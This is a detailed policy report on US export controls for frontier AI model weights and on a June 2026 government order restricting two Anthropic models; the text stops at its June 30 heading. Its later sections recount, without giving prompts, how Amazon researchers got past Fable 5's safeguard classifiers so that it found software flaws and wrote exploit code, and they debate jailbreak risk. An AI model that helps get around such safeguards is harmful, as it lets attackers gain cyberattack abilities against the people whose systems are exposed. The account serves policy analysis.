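# Export Controls on Frontier Language Models: Licenses, Exemptions and International Rules

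## What is an export control, and in what ways can a language model be exported?

Export controls are laws that require government permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge can go abroad or reach particular people. States designed them mainly for arms and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. In recent years the United States and China have begun to apply them to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models currently available, most of which are large language models.

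Much of the vocabulary of export controls comes from US law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, administers dual-use controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). It does so through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

Rules for shipped goods are hard to apply to a language model because a company can provide it in several ways. A US company might send the weights of its newest model (the learned numbers that make the model work) to a data center in Japan, answer prompts from a customer in Brazil, employ an Indian engineer in California, and post the weights of an older model on a public website. Export control law treats these acts differently, and lawyers disagree about whether it applies to one of them at all.

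### The parts of a control

Most exports do not need a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 736*, which contains the general prohibitions of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), lets anyone export an item without a license unless the regulations expressly require one. Whether they do depends on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will ultimately use it, what they will use it for, and any other conduct by the exporter, such as financing a weapons project.

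The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists controlled items on its Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code and a reason for control. In January 2025, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added code 4E091 for the weights of the most heavily trained closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. BIS's *Part 734* still contained a related rule on such weights in August 2026. However, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, BIS was not enforcing the 4E091 requirement. The entry is still the clearest example of how a control on weights can be written.

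For many listed items, the destination country then determines whether the reason for control triggers a license requirement. But BIS's requirement for 4E091 applies worldwide, so even a shipment to Japan needs a license or some exemption. Restrictions on end users and end uses apply separately, so an item that could otherwise go to Japan without a license may need one if the exporter knows that the recipient, or the recipient's project, falls under a prohibition.

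A license requirement only obliges the exporter to apply for a license. The likely outcome depends on the review policy, and three policies are common. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the license unless they find a reason against it. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant overcomes that default. Case-by-case review has no default. For 4E091, BIS chose a presumption of approval for Japan and a list of other partners, and a presumption of denial for everyone else.

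The policy for reviewing license applications can matter as much as the license requirement itself. In January 2026 BIS kept the license requirement for sending Nvidia's H200 and comparable AI chips to China, but a rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exporters who met certain conditions. For example, shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when denial is no longer the default.

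Among other penalties, BIS can issue a denial order, which takes away a party's export privileges and bars others from taking part in many of that party's transactions. No license exception overrides a denial order. BIS also prohibits anyone from buying, storing, using, financing or servicing an item they know was exported unlawfully. A Japanese data center that knowingly stored unlawfully exported weights could therefore break American law even if it exported nothing itself.

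### Four kinds of exemption

People use the word "exemption" for four arrangements that have little in common except that each allows an export to go ahead lawfully.

| Kind of exemption | Who decides that it applies | Who can rely on it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item left out of scope | BIS, in the text of the rule | Everyone | BIS amends the rule |
| License exception | The exporter, against published conditions | Any exporter that meets them | BIS suspends or revokes it |
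| Individual license | BIS, on an application | The license holder, for the approved export | It expires, or BIS revokes it |
| Letter exempting named parties | The Commerce Department | Those whom the letter covers | The department withdraws it |

Scope is the broadest of these, because an exporter whose item falls outside the rules has no conditions to meet. The 4E091 entry excludes all published weights, as well as models trained with less than a set amount of computation.

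Under *Part 740* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rules, an exporter who uses a license exception certifies that it has met every condition. BIS can revoke any exception without notice on national security or foreign policy grounds. The relevant exception for weights is called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). It lets companies headquartered in the United States, Japan and other listed places receive controlled weights almost anywhere outside the countries of concern, provided they follow set security measures. The company in the example would probably use this exception to send its weights to Japan without applying for a license.

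The review policy applies only to the individual license, because it is the only one of the four that an exporter applies for under a published standard. This license usually carries conditions, and breaking them is itself a violation.

The letter is the rarest and least predictable form. On June 26, 2026, two weeks after the Commerce Department restricted two models made by the AI developer Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that "a license will no longer be required" to supply one of them, Claude Mythos 5, to certain parties. Reddie reported that the letter covered entities named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the relief depended on a list of names, a competitor of those entities could not qualify by meeting the same standard.

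### Weights, prompts and training compute

A language model consists of an architecture and a very large set of numbers called weights. The architecture determines which mathematical operations the model performs on a user's input. Before training, the output is close to meaningless, and training adjusts the weights until the output is useful. Developers often publish their architectures, and competitors can reverse-engineer many of the others, so BIS considered the weights the part worth controlling.

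To decide which weights to control, BIS needed a measure of how powerful a model is, and it settled on training compute, the number of mathematical operations that go into training. The usual estimate follows from simple counting. When a model processes one token (a word or a piece of one), each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations for a model with N weights, or parameters. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards costs about twice as much again, 4N. Training on D tokens therefore takes about

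C ≈ 6 × N × D

operations. In some designs only part of the model works on any given token, and then N counts only these active parameters. Suppose the company's newest model has 1 trillion active parameters and its engineers trained it on 20 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, a fifth above the 10^26 at which BIS drew the line for 4E091. With 16 trillion tokens the same design would have come to 9.6 × 10^25 and stayed outside. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total, while collecting and preparing the data does not. BIS called compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and left room for a better measure, which seems right: two models on either side of such a line may differ very little in what they can do.

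A copy of the weights is valuable because running a model takes far less computation than training it. Answering a prompt needs only the 2N step, so a reply of 1,000 tokens takes around 2 × 10^15 operations, about one sixty-billionth of the training total. Anyone who obtains the file can skip the months of training on thousands of advanced chips and needs only enough computing power to generate replies. The file is also easy to move. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion parameters fill two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

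Hosted access gives a customer much less than a copy of the weights does. The weights stay on the provider's servers, and the customer sends prompts and receives answers through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The provider can log what the customer asks, refuse some requests and close the account. It can also withdraw the model. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, the company switched both off for all customers, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A provider can't withdraw a copy of the weights stored on someone else's computer. The holder can run the copy in private, alter it and pass it on, and can more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from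 helping with tasks such as making a biological weapon. One reason BIS gave for scrutinizing every application to export weights was that further spread would be hard to prevent after even one diversion.

An open-weight release goes further, since anyone can download the weights and the developer gives up all control over who uses the model. It also lets outside researchers examine the model and small firms adapt it to uses the developer would not have pursued.

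A customer who receives only a model's answers can still copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training another model on those answers. The Brazilian customer could save a large number of answers and train its own model on them without having the original weights. BIS addressed this in a technical note to 4E091. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations use unpublished data that a single other model generated, the developer has to count the operations spent generating that data toward the model's total. If the other model's weights are also unpublished, the developer has to count the operations spent training it as well. Suppose the customer spends 3 × 10^25 operations on training, a fifth of them on the saved answers. That is well below the threshold, but adding the American model's 1.2 × 10^26 and the operations spent generating the answers brings the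 total above 1.5 × 10^26. BIS claimed authority over such foreign models if the developer trained them on chips that fall under the EAR. It is unclear how BIS would find out what training data a developer in Brazil had used.

### Which of the four acts is an export?

A company that sends a model's weights from the United States to Japan is clearly exporting them. BIS defines an export as any actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, in any manner, so uploading the weights counts, as does carrying them on a disk, even if the company still owns the file. The copy remains under American jurisdiction once it is abroad. Moving it from Japan to Singapore is a reexport. Giving it to another operator within Japan, or putting it to a new use there, is an in-country transfer, which BIS defines as a change of end user or end use within one foreign country.

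Sending or storing unclassified technology abroad does not count as an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it throughout and nobody deliberately stores it in a country of concern. An encrypted backup of a model's weights in Japan could qualify for this exception. But a data center has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and giving someone the means to decrypt them can require the same authorization as giving them the weights.

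The case of the engineer in California may involve an export even though nothing crosses a border. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, in this case India. Just letting the engineer inspect the material can count as a release. BIS's *Deemed Exports* explains that the rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or people with certain protected statuses, so it would not apply if the engineer had a green card.

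The deemed export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the machine-readable form of a program. BIS classed model weights as technology, so the rule applies to them. If it had classed them as object code, the rule would not have covered a foreign engineer's access to them. BIS then exempted employees of companies headquartered in the United States or a listed partner country from the license requirement in entry 4E091. At such a company, the engineer's access would be a deemed export, but the employer would not need a license. The June 2026 order to Anthropic had no such exemption and applied to the company's own foreign staff.

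Posting the older model's weights makes them available in every country at once, and it is the only one of the four acts that clearly falls outside the EAR. The regulations don't cover "published" software and technology, meaning material that a company has made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Weights shared with a chosen group of partners under a confidentiality agreement would not count as published. BIS has set limits on this exclusion and could add more. Some encryption software stays under control even after publication, and so do files ready to be fed into a machine that makes firearms. BIS considered open-weight models in 2025 and decided that, for the time being, the benefits of publication outweighed the risks.

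The customer in Brazil is the disputed case. The weights stay where they are and only prompts and answers cross the border, so on a traditional reading no controlled item has moved. In 2025 BIS placed no new restrictions on access through applications and APIs, saying this would let the world use the most advanced models while the files stayed secure. The order of June 2026 nevertheless cut off foreign users of hosted models. Greenberg Traurig then warned companies that an API call built into an internal tool might count as an export, or as a deemed export if a foreign employee triggered it.

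## What did the 2025 US rule on model weights require, and whom did it exempt?

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion was the first US rule to put model weights on a control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it on January 13, 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, and gave companies until May 15 to comply. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips. BIS reasoned that a country could get a frontier model by obtaining either the weights or enough chips to train its own, so it controlled both. The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before the compliance date, but BIS did not formally repeal it until November 2026.

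### How the entry for weights worked

The entry, 4E091, covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS set the threshold there because companies already stored the weights of smaller models all over the world and foreign developers offered similar ones, so a lower threshold would have achieved little. BIS also chose it because government experts expected the next generation of models, those at 10^26 and above, to make it much easier to carry out activities that threaten national security. The law firm Perkins Coie wrote in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) that the threshold was roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the day. The control therefore applied to no existing model when BIS issued it.

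BIS justified the worldwide license requirement by pointing to Chinese companies that had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without restrictions. It considered model weights even harder to contain than chips.

BIS treated transfers differently depending on the destination and where the recipient had its headquarters. Lawyers soon described the countries as falling into three tiers.

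| Tier | Countries | Weights under 4E091 | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | License exception for companies based there; otherwise a presumption of approval | License exception, with a certificate from the recipient |
| 2 | All others, including India, Brazil, Poland and Israel | Presumption of denial, unless the recipient belongs to a tier 1 company | Presumption of approval up to a quota for each country, then denial |
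| 3 | Macau and 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

BIS described its review policy for weights inconsistently. In one passage of the preamble, it applied a presumption of denial to every application, reasoning that a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model. In a later paragraph-by-paragraph explanation of the regulation, it applied a presumption of approval to tier 1 destinations. Perkins Coie read the policy as depending on the recipient's headquarters rather than the destination. No licensing practice developed that might have settled the question.

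BIS also tried to close some ways around the control. 4E091 covered foreign models, so an Indian company that trained a controlled model on Nvidia chips would have needed a license to send it to a customer in Brazil. A recipient of chips under the tier 1 exception had to certify that it would not rent out enough computing power for a company from outside tier 1 to train a 4E091 model. BIS warned American cloud companies to look closely at any tier 1 customer whose parent company was outside tier 1 if they were going to train a controlled model and hand over the weights.

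### The exemptions and the reasons for them

Published weights were exempt however capable the model was. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained above 10^26 operations at the time, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, partly because closed developers had private methods that got better performance from the same computation. It promised to keep monitoring the risks. Under the exemption, a developer could publish a model's weights to the whole world without a license, even though it needed one to share them privately with a trusted company in India.

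Users of open models often train them further and keep the result private. BIS exempted these private models from export controls if the extra training used fewer than 2 × 10^25 operations, or fewer than a quarter of the number needed to match the best open model, whichever limit was higher.

BIS also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open model. An attacker could download the open model and would have no reason to steal a weaker one, so controlling the weaker one would only burden its developer. BIS assigned the comparison to the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models. A company could classify its own model using published guidance or a technical opinion from those two bodies, or ask BIS to classify it.

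For models that remained under control, the only license exception was AIA, described earlier. BIS created the exception because it expected American developers to need copies of their models abroad to serve foreign customers well. A recipient and its ultimate parent both had to be headquartered in tier 1 countries. BIS chose these countries because their governments had taken steps against diversion and their firms were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served interests shared with the United States.

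The exporter first had to make sure the facility storing the weights met three sets of security requirements. Perkins Coie summarizes them as baseline security for chips and data, cybersecurity measures specific to AI, and standards for vetting and managing personnel. Because facilities would need time to comply, BIS postponed these requirements until January 15, 2026, eight months after the date set for the rest of the rule.

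Trusted data center status, which BIS called validated end-user authorization, was separate and covered only chips. It affected models by determining where companies could build the clusters to train them. A company based in tier 1 could apply for a universal version and then build data centers in any tier 1 or tier 2 country under one authorization. It could place at most 25 percent of its AI computing power in tier 2 and at most 7 percent in any single tier 2 country, and an American company had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company with a million identical chips could have put at most 70,000 of them in India.

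Companies based in tier 2 could apply for a national version, valid in one country at a time. Its ceiling rose from 633 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip power, in early 2025 to about 5.1 billion in 2027. That is an increase from roughly 40,000 high-end chips to 320,000, using Perkins Coie's conversion. BIS set the ceilings to stay about a year behind the clusters it expected frontier training to need. An Indian company with this status could have run a very large data center but would still have needed a license to hold the weights of an American frontier model.

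### Three models under the rule

The exemption for weaker closed models meant that 10^26 was only a minimum. If R is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best open one, a closed model came under control only when its own training reached

T = max(10^26, R)

Suppose the best open model, Cedar, took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and officials decide that matching it takes the same amount, so R = 2 × 10^26. Two American companies have closed models, Alder and Birch. Alder took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and outperforms Cedar, while Birch took 1.5 × 10^26 and performs worse than Cedar. Another developer then publishes a much stronger model, and officials raise R to 4 × 10^26.

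| Model | Weights | Training operations | Controlled when R is 2 × 10^26? | Controlled when R is 4 × 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Closed | 3 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| Birch | Closed | 1.5 × 10^26 | No | No |
| Cedar | Published | 2 × 10^26 | No | No |

Before the new release, Alder's developer could use AIA to send the weights to a Japanese company, whether its secure data center was in Osaka or Mumbai. Sending them to an Indian company in Mumbai would have required a license, and the application would have faced a presumption of denial. The developer also could not use AIA for an Indian company's subsidiary in Osaka, because its parent was Indian, and the chances of getting a license depended on the point BIS had left unclear.

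After the new release, none of these transfers needs a license under 4E091, although the separate bans on particular end users and end uses still apply. The release also doubles the number of operations users can add to an open model in private, from 5 × 10^25 to 10^26. The new model's developer could be anywhere, so a Chinese laboratory could have freed American companies from an American license requirement by publishing a good enough model. This follows from BIS's reasoning, since there is little point in guarding a model weaker than one anyone can download. But it also meant that the control could protect only the lead that closed models had over open ones, and would cover nothing if that lead disappeared.

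R would have been hard to determine in practice. BIS defined it as the number of operations needed to match the best open model on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", but didn't name the benchmarks. R also depended on whose training methods officials assumed. If a leading American company could use its private methods to match Cedar with only 1.2 × 10^26 operations, then R might be 1.2 × 10^26 and Birch would need a license after all. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a BIS press release, described the exemption as covering any closed model less powerful than the best open one. But the note to 4E091 compared training operations, so a company that used 2.5 × 10^26 operations to train a model worse than Cedar would still have fallen under the control.

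### Objections and replies

The American chip and technology industries widely panned the rule, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes*. They were probably more immediately concerned about chips than weights, because the worldwide license requirement for chips and the country quotas affected existing sales, while 4E091 applied to models that did not exist yet. Perkins Coie thought the rule contained perhaps the most complex export controls BIS had ever issued.

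US partners and allies also protested the rule's impact, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The tiers divided close partners from one another. Ten of the European Union's 27 members were in tier 1 and the other seventeen were in tier 2. A tier 2 country had a default quota of 790 million units of processing performance through 2027, or about 50,000 high-end chips.

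Officials replied that tier 2 countries had several ways to get more chips. A government could double its country's quota by giving the United States security assurances, and companies could apply for trusted data center status. Small orders, up to about 1,700 high-end chips a year for each recipient, did not count toward the quota. Jake Sullivan, then the national security advisor, argued that the rule would keep frontier training in the United States and closely allied countries, spread American AI abroad, and give foreign partners more clarity. Officials also told critics that American companies needed the restrictions to stay ahead of Chinese competitors.

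The defenders' best argument for the weight controls was that BIS had put no new limits on hosted access. A Polish company could still use the most capable American models over the internet, and would have needed a license only to store the weights itself. This argument holds for most commercial users, but it is weaker for a government or company that wants to keep sensitive data on its own machines or fears a cutoff like the one in June 2026.

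### The rule's withdrawal and present status

Biden officials said they had consulted the incoming Trump team about the rule, according to news reports cited in Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it was abandoning the rule. The research firm Kharon reported that the agency cited the rule's "burdensome" requirements. BIS also published new guidance that day focused on China, which warned that using certain Huawei AI chips could violate US export controls.

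BIS said that day that it would publish a notice rescinding the rule, that its officials would not enforce it in the meantime, and that a replacement would follow at some point, according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Much of the later confusion arose because many readers thought the rule had already been rescinded. Ten days later, *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, described it as rescinded. But a press release can't remove a regulation from the Code of Federal Regulations, and 4E091 stayed there for another eighteen months.

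BIS nearly removed it in early 2026. On February 26, the agency sent the White House a final rule to rescind portions of the framework, but it withdrew the rule in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the May 2025 announcement was a rule. The GAO decided on May 12, 2026 that the order not to enforce the framework counted as one. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must submit a new rule to Congress before it can take effect, and BIS had not done so. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the framework still legally bound companies. The government had five years to bring a case, so a later administration might pursue exports that BIS was ignoring. Pillsbury advised exporters of covered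 weights to keep checking their transactions against the framework.

BIS formally rescinded the framework's regulations in an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), mainly concerns Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centers, but it also states that BIS never enforced the framework's regulations. Morrison Foerster confirms that the repeal removed 4E091. BIS kept a few of the framework's chip provisions, including the license exception for chip supply chains. The interim rule already has legal force, but BIS is taking comments on it until January 19, 2027.

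4E091 stayed on the books, unenforced, until it was removed on November 19, 2026, so sources that called it repealed in 2025 were wrong at the time. Companies that exported covered weights without a license between May 2025 and November 2026 may in theory still be liable, but a prosecution seems unlikely because BIS had announced that it would not enforce the rule. As of December 2026, the Commerce Control List has no entry specifically for frontier model weights. A license requirement for them would have to rest on the general rules about end users and end uses, or on an order to a particular company, such as the one Anthropic received.

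## How was the June 2026 license requirement on two Anthropic models imposed, eased and withdrawn?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed, eased and withdrew the requirement in three letters to Anthropic between June 12 and June 30, 2026. The letters bound only Anthropic.

| Letter | Models | What Lutnick did | Who gained an exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Required a license for every foreign destination and every foreign person | Nobody |
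| June 26 | Mythos 5 only | Exempted named parties | Organizations in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees |
| June 30 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Withdrew the June 12 requirement | Not needed |

### The two models before June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model, which the company rated better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a program in which trusted organizations use the model for cyber defense.

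Glasswing had already caused friction with the government. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that Anthropic first gave Mythos to 12 American technology and financial firms in April, then to about 40 more American software companies. Anthropic later sent the government a list of 111 further organizations, many of them overseas, and officials approved the list. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. If the lists did not overlap, the total was a little over 200 organizations.

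Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. Some news accounts identified it as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, and therefore before anyone had reported a way around the model's safeguards.

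### June 12: a license for every foreign person

That report came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a supplier of its computing power. Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and the model identified a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon notified Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another subject, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all developers' frontier models, according to Herrera and Nolan. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

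A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials called the company at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat." Anthropic left them up. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched both models off everywhere. On Axios' account, the 90 minutes had run out almost three hours before the letter came, though some later summaries, such as Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), treat them as the time allowed to comply with the letter.

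Lutnick required Anthropic to apply for an individual license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located." Bloomberg obtained the text, which appears in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lawyers call this an is-informed letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company that it needs a license for certain exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without a published rule or comment period. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but the government had never before used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

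The term "foreign person" covers organizations incorporated outside the United States as well as individuals, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The requirement therefore applied to a British bank in London, a Canadian employee of a company in Ohio and Anthropic's own foreign engineers in San Francisco. Unlike 4E091, the letter made no exception for close allies.

*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, reported that Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. One of the regulations he relied on concerns that risk, so he had to name it, but he did not explain what military uses he had in mind or describe the evidence. The story is therefore compatible with Bloomberg's report that he gave no basis for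 the restrictions. He set no end date, laid out the procedure for license applications and threatened criminal and civil penalties. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Anthropic said it cut off its American customers as well because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time. It already barred use from within China, but a user's location does not reliably indicate nationality. A user in Chicago might be an Indian student, whose use the department now treated as an export to India. Lutnick's letter also covered every foreign destination, so Anthropic could not serve an American citizen working in Paris either.

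In principle, Anthropic could have complied more narrowly by closing Fable 5 to everyone abroad and readmitting users in the United States once they had proved citizenship or permanent residency. American manufacturers of controlled goods carry out similar checks on their staff, but they know their employees. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and it could not have built a nationality check for all of them in an evening. Many would have used the model through another company's software, where Anthropic sees that company's account and has little idea who is typing.

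The argument is weaker for Mythos 5. Its users were a small group of organizations that Anthropic knew by name, and some of the American ones could perhaps have limited access to citizens and permanent residents within days. The rule would still have kept out Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein warned that a control on employees' access could exclude researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

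The shutdown also gave officials what they had demanded at 1 p.m. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within a few weeks. It is unclear whether Lutnick's department expected a rule about foreigners to have the effect of a ban.

### Two accounts of the same day

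Officials and Anthropic broadly agree on the order of events but disagree about what they told each other and how dangerous the bypass was. The government's version comes mainly from unnamed officials and from David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, who posted it on X. Some of the harshest statements appear in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic's version comes from people close to the company and from its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night.

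| Point in dispute | Officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Release on June 9 | Anthropic fell short of expectations that officials had set beforehand | The government tested Fable 5 and approved its release |
| Warning | Officials spent hours asking the company to act and used export controls as a last resort | One call gave the company 90 minutes to remove both models |
| Evidence | A partner whom both sides trusted had demonstrated the bypass | Officials gave no details on the call or in the letter, and only spoken evidence by that night |
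| Response | Chief executive Dario Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5 | The company never refused to fix anything |
| Availability | The company claimed that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |
| Severity | The bypass opened up the full cyber abilities of the stronger model | It revealed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find |

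The dispute may be partly about what counts as a refusal. Amodei argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow, and Bessent told him during one of them that he was making a bad decision, according to press reports collected in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Fable 5 stayed available throughout. An official who wanted it down that afternoon could reasonably call this a refusal, while Anthropic could reasonably reply that it had questioned the danger but never declined to make a repair.

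Anthropic could guess what the government was worried about, even if officials told it very little. Amazon had already notified the company of the bypass, and by that night Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis for the order. Its complaint about missing details is still fair, because it had to guess and had 90 minutes to remove its main product.

The published evidence on severity favors Anthropic. The company later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and several weaker ones could identify them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tried on the one exploit demonstration could reproduce it, even Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic had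 given her the report, so her review was not fully independent. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company's position. Sacks wrote that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon," but officials do not seem to have published tests that support this.

The public version of Fable 5 depended on its safeguards, which gave officials a better argument than the severity of this bypass. Anthropic itself considered the underlying model too dangerous for general release. If Amazon could find a gap within two days of the launch, someone else might find a wider one. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not raise the same concern because none exceeded the level Mythos had set.

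Anthropic's answer rests on the design of its classifiers, which block many requests that are probably harmless to leave a safety margin around the dangerous ones. The company said Amazon's technique fell within that margin, because it got the model to do routine defensive work that the classifiers would normally have blocked as a precaution. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful abilities. But Anthropic thought someone probably would eventually, which put it closer to the government's position than the two sides' statements suggest. They disagreed about how much risk of a worse bypass to accept before taking a model away from its users, and the government had no published standard for deciding that.

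Two other explanations circulated. Semafor reported that people in the government suspected a group linked to China had already used Amazon's technique. That would explain the hurry, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations. Some critics thought the government was retaliating for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, but Sacks denied that this was the motive.

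In its June 12 statement, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to stop a release, provided that the power came from a statute with a fair and transparent process. But it objected to the standard implied by the letter. It argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps, so a rule that removed a model for having one would halt nearly all new releases.

### June 26: the annex of trusted partners

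Anthropic's technical staff met officials in person and by video over the following days, but the talks had stalled by June 16, according to Herrera and Nolan. Ten days later, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that safeguards were now sufficient for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that Annex A of the letter named these partners.

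American organizations needed an exemption from the export control because most large American companies employ foreign citizens. The June 12 letter never stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos 5 to a US citizen inside the United States, but any foreign employee who opened the model could have put Anthropic in breach. After June 26, Anthropic only had to know which organization a user worked for, not the user's citizenship, which removed the obstacle behind the original shutdown. An Indian engineer could use Mythos 5 at a listed bank but not at an unlisted one. The exemption mentions only employees, so a listed bank's foreign contractors presumably still needed a license.

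Neither the department nor Anthropic appears to have published the annex. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the first report of the letter, put the number at more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, also gave a figure of over 100 US-based companies and federal agencies. Anthropic referred to US organizations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure," as quoted in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, described a small group of American cybersecurity firms, which does not fit the other descriptions well.

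None of these accounts mentions a foreign organization. Four days later Anthropic was still discussing access for Glasswing's international partners with the government, which suggests that the annex included few or none of them. The earlier list of 111 organizations was similar in length to the annex but included many that were overseas, so the June 26 letter probably allowed less foreign access than the government had approved a few weeks before.

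The department used an export control to decide which American organizations got Mythos 5 first. Lutnick published no criteria for joining the list in Annex A, and he reserved the right to change it "at any time." An American hospital group not on the list could ask Anthropic or the department to add it, but either could decline without giving a reason.

Fable 5 stayed under the full requirement. Lutnick wrote that the other requirements would "remain in effect until further notice," according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Press accounts of the letter give no reason for leaving Fable 5 out. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but returned first, probably because officials could control its risk by choosing its users. They could not do that with Fable 5, a product for the general public. Fable 5 depended on its classifiers,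 which Amazon's report had called into question.

### June 30: the terms of withdrawal

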